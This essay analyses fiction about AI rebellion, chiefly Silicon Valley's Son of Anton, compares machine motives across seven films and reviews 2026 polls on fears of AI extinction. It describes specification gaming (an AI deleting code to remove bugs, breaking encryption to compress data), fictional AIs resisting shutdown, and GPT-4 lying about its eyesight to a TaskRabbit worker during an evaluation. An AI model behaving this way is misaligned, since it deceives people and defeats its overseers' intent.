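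The measures in the table are a reconstruction, because the characters never learn what the program was optimising. The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley takes a late series gamble* (2019) attributes the meat delivery to a literal reading of "cheap hamburgers". Price per burger is a plausible measure because buying in bulk lowers it. Suppose 40 cooked burgers cost $5 each, or $200 in total, and a wholesaler sells raw quarter-pound patties for 60 cents. Four thousand pounds of beef makes 16,000 patties, which cost $9,600. The bill is 48 times higher, but the price per burger is 88% lower, so a program that optimises only that price would score the order as a large improvement.

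Telling the AI to minimise the total bill would not solve the problem, because the cheapest option is to order nothing. Gilfoyle would also have to specify that he wants a cooked burger for each person, today. He would not have to explain this to a colleague, because anyone who works in an office already understands the purpose of a lunch order.

Son of Anton finds the best possible answer to the bugs by deleting the software. A careful engineer might remove 95 bugs out of 100, but an empty file has none. A more capable program would only reach that answer sooner. The score counts only bugs, so destroying working software doesn't lower it. Gilfoyle could require the code to pass its tests, but the program might then delete the tests, or write code that passes them and does nothing else. Williamson's humanoids follow similar reasoning when they stop people from driving or cooking, since people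 who do nothing have few accidents.

Gilfoyle suggests that deleting everything may have been the most efficient way to remove the bugs, "which is technically and statistically correct". He adds that they will never know for sure, because a neural network is a black box. An engineer can inspect every number inside it and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

### The ban that Richard breaks

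Richard bans Son of Anton from further work for Pied Piper. He is also hiding from his staff that the phone company AT&T has dropped their deal and chosen a rival, YaoNet. He hopes a success at the festival will win AT&T back. When the news comes out there, most of his engineers walk off, and PiperNet falters as more people connect to it. The remaining team suspects sabotage until Laurie, who now runs YaoNet, tells Richard that neither company's network can handle large numbers of users.

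Richard reacts by jumping on his laptop until it breaks. He then reworks Son of Anton so it can improve itself, and gives it full access to PiperNet. Gilfoyle is aghast, because the network is spread across thousands of phones and nobody can control it from the centre. Dinesh, another programmer, compares the plan to having a robot change a tyre while the car is on the freeway.

According to MEAWW's *‘Silicon Valley’ Season 6 Episode 6 sees PiperNet almost fail*, Richard has been working on a copy that Dinesh had already altered. The new system therefore combines the work of three people, none of whom fully understands it. Drones swoop at the crowd and the power fails. Then the network restarts and runs at 160% of its expected capacity and rising.

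One line in the episode, Richard's outburst against gradient descent, hints at how this could happen. Hunt (2019), in *Powering Down*, an interview with the show's co-creator Mike Judge and executive producer Alec Berg, reports that Judge cut much of Richard's ranting about the AI, but a technical consultant, Jonathan Dotan, asked him to restore this line. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly makes small changes to the network's numbers, each in the direction that reduces a measured error. This can produce excellent results on whatever the error measures, but it doesn't protect anything the measure leaves out. At RussFest, Richard can see that capacity has gone up, but not how the system increased it.

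### One full stop too few

The last episode, "Exit Event", which Berg wrote and directed, aired on 8 December 2019. In it, AT&T has come back, and PiperNet is days away from reaching hundreds of millions of people. The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley goes big and goes home* (2019) recounts a scene in which Monica, who has joined Pied Piper, gives Richard a framed picture of his text message confirming the deal. He had typed four full stops, but the picture shows three.

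PiperNet has shortened the message to save space. The text was encrypted, so the network must have found a way to read it to identify which character to drop. Richard had given it the job of compressing data. Compression works by finding patterns, which good encryption hides, so a program trying to make every message as small as possible can do better by breaking the encryption first. Nobody had told PiperNet to leave private messages unread. That requirement was as obvious to Richard as cooked burgers were to Gilfoyle, because Richard had promised Congress that his internet would protect people's privacy.

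The damage is much harder to notice this time. A two-ton delivery of meat is obvious, but the only sign that PiperNet can read private messages is one missing dot in a text that almost nobody except Richard would have checked.

*Silicon Valley Ethics* (2020), a post on the theory-of-computing blog Computational Complexity, quotes dialogue explaining that the AI has found "a general solution to discrete log in polynomial time". Finding a discrete logarithm means reversing a calculation that is easy to do but hard to undo. For example, someone might raise 3 to a secret power, 4, to get 81, then divide by 17 and keep only the remainder, 13. Anyone who knows only the 3, the 17 and the 13 has to work backwards to find the 4. Trying every possibility works with numbers this small, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the answer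 in a reasonable time. Many encryption systems depend on that difficulty.

"Polynomial time" means that the work grows fairly slowly as the numbers get longer, so using longer numbers would not protect a secret for long. This breaks only encryption that depends on discrete logarithms, but the characters expect PiperNet to keep learning until it can break the other kinds too. Morrow's *‘Silicon Valley’ cracks its last jokes* lists banks, power grids and nuclear weapons among the things that would no longer be secure.

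### Why the launch has to fail

Removing the AI would leave Richard with the network that collapsed at the festival. Keeping the AI but blocking its method of breaking encryption would not be much safer, because it would still perform better if it found another method. The process that makes PiperNet work also gives the AI its ability to break encryption, so there is no separate fault to repair.

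Cancelling the launch wouldn't solve the problem either, because the team fears that others "will try to copy or reverse engineer everything that we've built". If the company gave up a working network days before a huge launch, rivals would wonder what it had found. If the network fails humiliatingly in public, they are more likely to conclude that the idea was worthless. The team therefore decides to ruin its own launch and let the world believe that PiperNet never worked.

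Book and Film Globe's *Uncanny Valley* objects that this makes things too easy for Richard. Real companies have to work out how to fix a product that may be inherently dangerous while staying in business, whereas he only has to choose between saving the world and ending it. The criticism is reasonable, because nobody in the show asks whether Pied Piper should warn banks and governments that this kind of encryption can fail. Secrecy protects the public from Pied Piper's version, but someone else could make the same discovery later, and the public would be unprepared.

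Computational Complexity makes the opposite complaint, that the team gives up too much. A character points out that PiperNet could bring the internet to refugees and poor students, speed up genomic research and help cure cancer. The blogger would "take broken encryption over cancer any day", and notes that some secure methods would survive. One is the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which both sides share in advance and use once. The blogger suggests handing out such keys on USB drives, which would work for an embassy but is hard to imagine for every online purchase. A reader replies that the benefits might be greater in the long run, but the initial chaos could prevent anyone from getting that far. The reader has the better argument, because nuclear weapons would be exposed.

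### Whether Dinesh can be trusted

The finale gets much of its suspense from Dinesh's greed. He knows he wants the money badly, and he warns the others that if he has any chance to stop them, "I will sabotage your sabotage." He tells them to cancel his access to the company's systems, keep him away from the launch and ignore anything he says. Jared, the company's business manager, calls this the most courageous act of cowardice he has ever seen.

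The team secretly replaces the AI's code with a version that will fail. Two employees who don't know about the plan, John and Gabe, notice that the code is wrong and restore the original. Dinesh finds out just before the launch, but his friends have promised not to listen to him. He then has to destroy PiperNet himself, and he does, according to TV Insider's *‘Silicon Valley’ Series Finale*.

The team's attempt to jam the network makes a high-pitched tone that people can't hear but rats can, and rats pour through the streets. Berg told Hunt that the idea came from a consultant whose downstairs neighbour had an ultrasonic pest repellent, which drove vermin up into the consultant's flat. One of the writers then noticed how well the idea suited a company called Pied Piper.

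Unlike HAL and Skynet, Son of Anton does nothing to protect itself. The only resistance at Pied Piper comes from two conscientious employees. The AI shows no sign of disliking people or wanting power over them. It deletes code, orders meat and breaks encryption because each action scores well on a task someone gave it. The story barely fits the definition of an AI rebellion story, since the AI harms its makers' interests only by following their instructions too literally.

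Some critics described the show's AI as a rebel anyway. After the episode "RussFest", The A.V. Club's critic thought it increasingly plausible that Pied Piper would create Skynet. Paste's *The Silicon Valley Series Finale Fittingly Rewards Failure as Success* says that "the robot revolution has arrived", although no robot revolts in the episode. These critics seem to have borrowed a motive from familiar stories of AI rebellion and given it to a program that has none.

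Viewers also know early on that the world survives, because part of the finale is a documentary set ten years later, in which the characters look back on Pied Piper's collapse. The threat of global disaster therefore can't provide all the tension. The rest comes from not knowing how the launch will fail or whether the characters will give up a fortune.

### What the makers lose, and who is to blame

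Because of the sabotage, the team members lose a deal worth billions, their company and their reputations. Television comedians mock the collapse and investors dump the stock. Nobody on the team can explain that the technology worked, so they have to accept the blame for one of the greatest failures in the history of their industry. The decision also harms people who had no say in it. Russ Hanneman loses most of his money, though he makes it back by investing in hair transplants.

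Richard and his team give up great wealth and fame, but their punishment doesn't last. Ten years later, Richard is a professor of ethics in technology at Stanford, in a post named after his old rival Gavin Belson. Gilfoyle and Dinesh run a successful cybersecurity firm and live next door to each other, still bickering. Jared works with the elderly and seems content.

The story blames the makers more than the program. Morrow asks whether the deleted code was really the AI's fault, when it had only failed to solve the problem as a human would. Gilfoyle gave it vague orders because he was in a hurry. Richard knew that it had just destroyed some of his company's software, and he gave it the whole network because he could not bear to lose the AT&T deal. The A.V. Club's finale review sees this as a central theme of the series, in which everyone is the architect of their own destruction. The pressure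 on Richard also comes from his investors and rivals, much as the demand for cheap labour drives the factory in *R.U.R.*

The makers at Pied Piper can stop completely, which Gall says nobody in *R.U.R.* dared to demand. Their choice is easier because they act before the public depends on their product. A few weeks after launch, hundreds of millions of people would have been using PiperNet, and a small group of friends could hardly have shut it down in secret.

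### The missing flash drive

Richard kept one copy of the code on a flash drive. At the end of the finale, he offers to show it to the documentary makers, but he can't find the drive in his office and worries about where it could be.

He may have mislaid the drive, or someone may have taken it; the episode doesn't show which. Morrow wonders whether the technology survives through Monica, who says she works for a non-profit in Washington but evidently works for the National Security Agency, which would have an obvious use for it. Berg confirmed her employer in Entertainment Weekly's *Silicon Valley boss on cliffhanger series finale, who popped up* (2019), but he didn't connect her with the drive. He explained the scene as a joke about people who "create this doomsday device" and then forget where they put it. He and his colleagues joked that the search for the drive could be a film, but they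 had no plans to make one.

Though the scene is a joke, it undoes much of the sacrifice. The public failure was supposed to convince people that PiperNet was not worth copying, but anyone who finds the lost flash drive will have a working version. The warning has faded too. When the friends visit the house where they founded the company, they meet a student with a start-up idea who has never heard of Pied Piper. People in *Silicon Valley* regain control of the AI without anyone being killed, but keeping that control depends on nobody finding the drive.

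### What the writers intended and what critics saw

The writers added the dangerous AI late. Berg told Hunt that the show was about a man who "invented fire" and had to decide what to do with it. For several seasons, they planned to have Richard give his algorithm away instead of making a fortune from it. In remarks that Collider reprints from The Hollywood Reporter, Judge says they arrived at the final version only while writing the last season, when their consultants told them about a theoretical "end of encryption". Richard gives up his company in both versions, but in the final one he has to keep his invention from everyone instead of sharing it.

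Berg said the finale raises the question of whether technology is meant "to push, serve, or enslave humanity", but his example was the typewriter keyboard. He repeated the popular story, which historians dispute, that its makers arranged the letters awkwardly to slow typists down and stop the keys from jamming. His point was that an invention may not always be good for people, and that can be true without a hostile machine. Judge was more interested in Richard, who "did get to save the world" but could never tell anyone.

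Many critics found the ending dark. The A.V. Club gave the episode an A and called it one of the darkest of the series. A review on the website of the TV station KVIA, *‘Silicon Valley’ cleverly follows the Pied Piper story to a logical end*, calls it an unexpectedly sobering cautionary tale about technology run amok and the moral responsibilities of people in the industry. One reader of The A.V. Club thought the writers had come to see Silicon Valley as frightening rather than ridiculous. Another would have preferred the AI to escape and quietly start improving society, by making online comments kinder and influencing world politics. That ending would have been much closer to Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", because the AI would really have taken charge.

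Other critics found the plot familiar. Book and Film Globe calls the finale "one more infinite loop" of the show's usual story, in which Richard succeeds and then loses everything, though it found the missing drive "pitch black" and wanted more jokes like it. Eggplante's *Silicon Valley 6.6* had already called Richard's rescue of the festival especially contrived. Paste concedes that the formula is repetitive but admires its consistency. Judge seems to have shared the concern, since he says in TVLine's *Why HBO's Silicon Valley Ended After 6 Seasons* that the characters could keep failing for only so long "without it getting old".

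The two reactions are compatible. The plot repeats an old pattern, but this time the team causes the failure on purpose, and for a darker reason than a lack of money or a rival's theft. Richard discovers that he has created a monster and kills it without first apologising and promising to do better, which Morrow thought "may have been the least realistic event in the entire show". If viewers agreed, the finale may have left them more worried about technology companies than about machines, a distrust that pollsters can ask about directly.

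Berg has drawn a similar contrast, saying in a remark quoted by Primetimer that his characters at least had "the foresight and the moral judgment to shut it down". In The Ankler's *‘Silicon Valley’ Creators* (2026), Judge thought people might find the series more relevant now because of AI. Berg said its premise had always been that people in the industry claim to be improving the world when they are really enriching themselves, but now "I don't think anyone's even pretending anymore."

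## How the machines' motives compare, and what critics make of them

Son of Anton, the program in *Silicon Valley*, has no goal beyond its tasks, while the robot Radius in *R.U.R.* wants to be master over people. The motives of the machines in the other five stories fall between these extremes.

| Story | What the machine wants | What sets it against people | Whom the story blames | Do people regain control? |
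|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | To rule people, then to exterminate them | An altered temperament and resentment of human masters | Managers, shareholders, governments and customers | No, though the robots are wearing out |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | To complete its mission and stay switched on | Conflicting orders, in Clarke's account, then a plan to disconnect it | Secretive officials, in Clarke's account; nobody clearly in the film | Yes, after four deaths |
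| *Colossus* (1970) | Peace under its own command | An order to prevent war that sets no limit on the means | The leaders who gave it missiles | No |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | To exterminate people | It sees everyone as a threat (1984); people try to switch it off (1991) | Hardly anyone (1984); an engineer (1991) | Yes, after a war that kills most of them |
| *Her* (2013) | To go on growing | It outgrows its user | Nobody | Nobody tries |
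| *Ex Machina* (2014) | To get out | Captivity and the threat of erasure | Its maker | No |
| *Silicon Valley* (2014–2019) | Nothing beyond its tasks | Instructions that it follows too literally | The programmers | Yes, unless someone finds the flash drive |

### Motives, triggers and blame

Skynet and the robots of *R.U.R.* want to dominate people, since both set out to exterminate humanity. Colossus takes command of the world but may still see its rule as a way to prevent war. Two or three of the seven machines therefore have this motive, depending on how one interprets Colossus.

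Governments armed all three, whereas HAL controls one spacecraft and Ava has a knife. Weapons and ambition may go together simply because a writer who wants a machine to conquer the world has to explain how it got the means. But these stories also give anyone they frighten a reason to fear governments.

The conflict starts with an attempt to switch the machine off only in *Terminator 2*, so such attempts matter less often than Skynet's fame might suggest. HAL and Ava learn of plans to disconnect or erase them only after the trouble has started, and nobody is trying to switch off Colossus or Radius when they turn on people.

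*R.U.R.*, *Colossus*, *Ex Machina* and *Silicon Valley* put most of the blame on the people who made or owned the machine. *2001* does too, if viewers accept Clarke's explanation. A machine's wish to dominate doesn't excuse its makers. Radius is more open about his ambition than any other machine, but *R.U.R.* also has the longest list of guilty humans.

People mostly regain control when they can still reach the machine. Bowman can reach HAL, but Colossus's makers can't reach Colossus. The human resistance in *The Terminator* is an exception, since it has to fight a long war before it can defeat Skynet.

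### How typical these machines are

Seven well-known stories can't show how common any of these motives is in fiction as a whole. Several researchers have studied larger samples, but to answer other questions.

In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (2021), Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, engineers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, studied 134 films and series to learn what people might expect of real robots. They found 108 different robots. They describe their films as among the best, but the only fixed requirement was a user rating above 5 out of 10 on the film website IMDb, and they chose among eligible titles mainly by current popularity. About a third of the titles came from the previous five years, and fewer than 6% were from before 1980.

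Of the 59 film robots in this sample that work as servants or assistants, 49 are loyal to their owners and ten are not.

But loyalty is a poor guide to whether a story contains a domination motive. The cyborg that hunts Sarah Connor perfectly obeys its orders, which come from Skynet. Some of the classification is also debatable. Saffari and colleagues cite Samantha from *Her* as a servant that stays in service until the end of the plot, although she leaves. The choice of titles matters too, because the *Terminator* films supply six of the 108 robots and Colossus is missing.

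The survey's discussion headed "Thirst for power" is mostly about people who use robotic technology to become superheroes, as in *Iron Man*. The survey also discusses why robots turn on people, and suggests that a machine's wish to survive or evolve can lead to war if it comes to see destroying humans as the first step. It cites *2001* and *I, Robot* as examples but doesn't count how often this happens.

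Oliveira and Yadollahi come closer to counting motives. They analysed 34 popular films and franchises with social robots, meaning robots that interact with people, and found polarised portrayals that emphasised either the robots' extraordinary social abilities or their violent and destructive motives. The sociable robots were slightly more common. The violent category is wider than domination, because it can include robots that somebody ordered to kill. A sample of social robots may also favour friendly ones.

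A third sample comes from *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023), a study by students at SWPS University in Warsaw, working with Wikimedia. The students analysed 51 films and 22 episodes of series. They started from the 100 most popular and 70 best-rated science-fiction titles on the Polish website Filmweb, and the 100 that had earned most at the box office. They kept those in which AI played a part, then added and dropped some titles by hand. They didn't intend the sample to be representative.

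According to the students, some machines in these works rebel because of a software error or because somebody removes their restrictions, while others resent unpaid servitude or want equal rights. The program in *Tron: Legacy* wants power because it thinks it would be a better leader than a human. The students count broader themes, but not how many machines have each motive. Of the 391 observations in their chart, 113 concern humanising machines by giving them bodies, emotions or relationships. Only 40 concern power relations, and that category also includes stories in which people hold power over machines.

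In her foreword to the students' report, Anna Mazgal, the director of Wikimedia Europe, makes a stronger claim than these figures support. She writes that in our culture technology must surpass people and then "inevitably begins to dominate them". She includes *Her* as an example of emotional dominance, and says that Theodore parts with his AI when he notices it loves others. In the film, the AI, Samantha, leaves him. Counting that as dominance would make the term broad enough to cover almost any unhappy ending.

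None of these three studies reports how many machines want to rule, replace or exterminate people. Popular and well-rated films would also be an odd basis for such a count. They include many family films, such as *WALL-E* and *Big Hero 6*, in which the robot is meant to be loved by children. They leave out low-budget, badly reviewed films in which a robot kills without explanation, as well as all novels and short stories. The share of hostile machines in everything people watch and read could therefore be higher than in these samples.

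Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, avoid some of these problems by analysing almost 100 recent works of science fiction. They also interviewed technologists and writers and held a workshop to find themes relevant to near-future AI policy. They contrast those themes with the killer robot, which they treat as the familiar story that policy needs to move past.

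People remember killer robots best, though loyal robot servants may outnumber them on screen. Isabella Hermann's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction* cites a 2019 survey for the German Informatics Society in which 76% of respondents knew the Terminator by name, more than knew any other fictional AI.

### Films and series of 2025 and 2026

Recent works portray these machines in different ways. The title character of the Apple series *Murderbot* (2025) is a part-organic security robot that hacks the software forcing it to obey. It could kill its clients, but it mostly watches soap operas and keeps protecting them. In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), engineers rebuild the murderous doll of the first film so that she can fight a military robot based on the same design.

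*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) returns to the older pattern. An AI called the Entity takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another and plans to wipe out humanity. In *Mercy* (2026), a detective has 90 minutes to convince an AI judge that he did not murder his wife. He is in danger because people set up the court to work this way.

*Murderbot* differs most from the seven stories in the table. Its machine has been armed and enslaved, like the robots in *R.U.R.*, and then frees itself, but it doesn't want to take revenge or rule, and mostly wants people to leave it alone. *The Final Reckoning* shows that, 41 years after *The Terminator*, a large studio still expected audiences to pay for a plot close to Skynet's.

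### Whether the stories are about machines at all

Several critics think these plots describe human society in disguise. Hermann, a political scientist who specialises in science fiction, argues this in *Terminator won't save us* (2018), an essay for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet. She describes science-fiction films as projections of very old wishes and fears, and reads *The Terminator* as expressing a longing for a saviour and *Ex Machina* as a feminist story of emancipation. In her view, AI in fiction has to become almighty, magical or mystical to carry such meanings.

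Hermann describes real AI as a technical tool for jobs such as translation, recruitment and detecting cancer. Its dangers are less dramatic than those in films. American police forces, for example, have used software that learns from past records and directs them towards groups they already suspected, mostly African Americans. She thinks films distract people from such problems. So do news articles about AI with pictures of the Terminator, and some German researchers started a Twitter hashtag, #notmyrobots, to collect misleading examples.

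Hermann (2024) argues in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* that Skynet and the ruling machine of *The Matrix* are metaphors for totalitarian, oppressive and exploitative systems in which dissent is impossible. In the 2020 television version of *Brave New World*, for example, an AI called Indra replaces the human world government of Aldous Huxley's novel. She also predicts that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* would turn its mysterious court into an AI, and *Mercy* came fairly close to this two years later.

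*Colossus* fits this interpretation best of the seven stories. Colossus watches its designer constantly, shoots programmers who resist and promises that people will learn to love it. Skynet fits less well than Hermann suggests, because a tyrant needs subjects and Skynet mostly wants to kill people. HAL doesn't oppress anyone, and in Clarke's account it is a victim of official secrecy. Samantha's only power over people is that she can leave them.

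The metaphor can also be applied very broadly. Hermann extends it to science itself, citing the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson's remark that science is the AI "we fear will take over". If a fictional AI can stand for a dictatorship, a court or a laboratory, it could probably stand for any large organisation that somebody dislikes, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the interpretation.

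Her claim that fiction distracts people has a different weakness, because some of these stories are about present-day problems. The plot of *Silicon Valley* depends on whether a company can read its users' private messages. Nathan in *Ex Machina* builds his robots with data that his search engine collected illegally. Both stories might make viewers think harder about how companies use their data. Finding out whether *The Terminator* makes people think less about biased policing would require studying its audiences.

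The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang likens the dangerous AI to a company, rather than to a regime as Hermann does. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the world in strawberry fields so it can pick more. Chiang pointed out that corporations already pursue a single goal in this way, without asking whether they should. He suspected that technology executives had based their idea of superintelligence on their own businesses.

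The lunch order in *Silicon Valley* could illustrate Chiang's essay. So could *R.U.R.*, particularly the commercial manager's excuse that demand controls the factory's output. But Colossus and HAL's secret orders came from governments, and neither Ava nor Samantha behaves much like a company. Chiang was in any case discussing predictions by people in the technology industry more than film plots.

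Amanda Gefter makes the broadest claim in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay published in Quanta Magazine in April 2026. It concerns tales in which AI develops a will to survive, seizes resources and manipulates people. According to the essay's summary, these tales "say more about us than they do about language models". Her main example is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television and in *The New York Times*. In his version, the AI model GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep robots off websites, so it asked a worker on Taskrabbit, a site where people hire help for small jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

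Gefter's essay, also published in Nautilus, compares this with transcripts from the organisation that ran the test. Researchers told GPT-4 to hire a human and gave it a Taskrabbit account, a credit card and the false name Mary Brown. They communicated with the worker on its behalf and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. Gefter thinks even the excuse about eyesight is unremarkable, because the internet is full of complaints about these puzzles from visually impaired people, which makes it a likely thing for such a system to write. When she tried to ask Harari about this, she failed the robot test on his website and had to hire a Taskrabbit worker, who also failed it.

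She is right that Harari's version leaves out most of the human help, which makes the model seem much more cunning. But her explanation doesn't make the lie harmless, because people can lose money to a plausible lie even if the liar is only producing likely sentences. In this case the researchers chose the false name, but the model supplied the excuse, and the worker believed it.

Gefter's claim has the same problem when applied to the seven stories. HAL and Skynet try to survive, and Ava manipulates Caleb, so a reader who accepts that language models have no will of their own could stop worrying about machines like these. But Son of Anton has no will, and it still deletes the company's software. Her argument therefore works better against some rebellion stories than others.

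### Who benefits from a literal reading

Some critics are more concerned with how the technology industry uses these stories. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people who speak earnestly of thinking machines take advantage of their audiences' familiarity with science fiction. She considers "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that researchers coined to attract money for a 1956 summer project. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, traces the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence to fiction, and thinks taking the fiction literally does harm. The title uses the words for living beings and machines in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), which Heffernan describes as being about a company that keeps telling a fairy tale about turning one into the other while the seas rise.

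In the Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball applies a similar argument to the news of autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, had left the AI company Anthropic and written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball was struck by how readily journalists accepted this. He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of debate by drawing on a long history of stories about intelligent machines and promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks both enthusiasts and doomsayers advertise the technology's enormous power.

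This may explain why a prediction of extinction sounds plausible to people who have never studied the subject, but the prediction could still be correct, even if it is familiar from films and convenient for a company. It is also unclear how convenient the prediction is. According to the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of either sincerity or marketing.

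The Los Angeles Times column itself blames humans. It argues that in recent incidents in which AI systems broke into computers, the people in charge had encouraged the behaviour and then "taken their eyes off the ball". It draws on Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who describes predictions of extinction as prophecies because they depend on assumptions nobody can test. Vermeer and his colleagues examined three possible routes to extinction, all of which would require human action: nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

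In most of the seven stories, the blame falls where the column puts it. The column goes further by saying that today's systems are "still under their handlers' control". Someone who has stopped watching a system may be responsible for what it does but has little control over it. Richard Hendricks is in that position when he connects Son of Anton to thousands of phones.

### When a metaphor is also a warning

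A story about AI can be a metaphor for something else and still describe a real hazard. Hermann accepts this, writing that fictional AI can address both real fears of uncontrolled technology and broader worries about power. *Colossus* comments on nuclear deterrence by showing a computer that its makers cannot switch off, which works only if the audience finds the computer believable.

Chiang's comparison may strengthen the case for worrying about AI. If a company full of people with consciences can do great harm by pursuing one number, a program with no conscience could plausibly do the same. The comparison can be quite accurate here, because in both cases something capable pursues a narrow goal and nobody is in a position to stop it.

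Feelings transfer less easily. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine each plot without the machine's emotions and see whether the danger remains:

- Son of Anton would delete the code just the same.
- Colossus would need only its order to prevent war to do most of what it does.
- HAL's conflicting orders could still lead it to kill the crew, if Clarke's explanation is right.
- Skynet could still resist being switched off because it had a task to finish, although its decades of hunting survivors would be harder to explain.
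- Radius's revolt makes little sense without his pride and hatred.
- Samantha has no reason to leave if she isn't curious.
- Ava is hard to place, since critics disagree about whether she feels anything.

Four of the seven stories therefore describe a danger that an unfeeling machine could pose. Only two of those four, *Colossus* and the *Terminator* films, involve a machine that takes over the world. Someone who rejects the idea of a power-hungry computer has good reason to dismiss Radius as a forecast, but not Son of Anton.

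*AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, by Shalizi and a co-author, offers a similar way to think about real systems. It rejects both the idea that AI is a coming god and the idea that it is a parrot. It compares language models to the tradition behind Homer's epics, whose singers rebuilt their poems at each performance from stock characters and situations instead of memorising them. On this account, an AI agent can both tell a story from such material and act it out. Breaking into a website does as much damage when the program is playing a part as when it hates the website's owner.

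### Is rebellion a Western preoccupation?

The Royal Society contrasts aggressive Western machines with friendly Japanese ones, which raises the possibility that other cultures don't share this fear. The larger film samples can do little to test this. Saffari and colleagues call their lack of Japanese animation "a huge drawback", and Bieńko and colleagues included only Western works. The Polish students nevertheless discuss *Ergo Proxy*, a 2006 Japanese animated series in which a virus makes robots self-aware and some of them murder people.

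Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy* contains another exception besides *Ergo Proxy*. The comic is a standard example of Japanese affection for robots, and its hero is a robot who protects people. But in "The Blue Knight", a story from the 1960s, mistreated robots rise up against humans and try to found their own country. Japanese writers have evidently found the plot useful too, though it is less common in Japan.

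A study of attitudes also weakens the usual contrast. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues reported on a questionnaire about negative feelings towards robots, completed by 467 people in seven countries. The Americans were the most positive and the Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants came from universities and half from online groups devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they don't represent their countries. The questions were about robots in general, not a revolt. But if the finding is right, Japanese fiction could have friendlier robots even if the Japanese public isn't fonder of them.

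Cave and Dihal's collection *Imagining AI* (2023) suggests that a division into two blocs is too simple. Its chapters cover Europe, the Americas, Africa and Asia, and it treats the English-speaking tradition as one among many. Neighbouring countries may also differ. HIIG describes Germans as particularly afraid and sceptical of AI compared with people in other countries, though they watch many of the same films.

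Research on Chinese fiction is at an earlier stage. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, a thesis from Aalto University in Finland, Nummi examines Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy" and Fei Dao's "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales" and argues that such stories may offer the rest of the world alternative ways of imagining AI. Two stories can show that alternatives exist, but they are too few to show that these are typical. Ken Liu translated both into English, and the stories that reach foreign readers may differ from those most popular in China.

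Engineers in Tehran studying what people expect of robots and students in Warsaw studying how popular culture portrays AI both ended up watching mostly American productions. The Iranian list included Skynet, and the Polish students discussed *The Terminator*. If audiences in both cities have grown up with the film, the story of machines rebelling may have spread well beyond the culture that produced it.

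## What the public says it fears

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, programs that pursue a task without step-by-step instructions.

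CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults on 16–18 September and found the same order. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

AI rebellion stories are not about people using AI as a weapon. The closest any of the seven stories comes is the massacre by robot soldiers in *R.U.R.*, which happens before any robot revolts.

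### Why the figures range from 27% to 73%

Pollsters have asked Americans in many ways whether AI might destroy humanity. Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll of 2,545 adults that ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos ran on 9–13 October. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran around the start of June.

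Yahoo and YouGov polled 1,770 adults in late October 2025, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) lists the statements they used. YouGov (2025) had asked 1,112 adult citizens a separate question that June.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers included | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
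| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Whether AI will destroy humanity | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 43% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High risk | 33% |
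| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |

The gap is partly due to the polls counting different answers. Public First's 63% includes 26% who saw only a moderate risk. Without them the figure is 37%, close to the 33% who chose "high risk" in the ABC poll a month later. Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to agree with, since a person need only be somewhat concerned about something that *could potentially* happen.

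The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. People who say they are concerned about extinction may think it is likely, or they may think it is unlikely but terrible enough to worry about.

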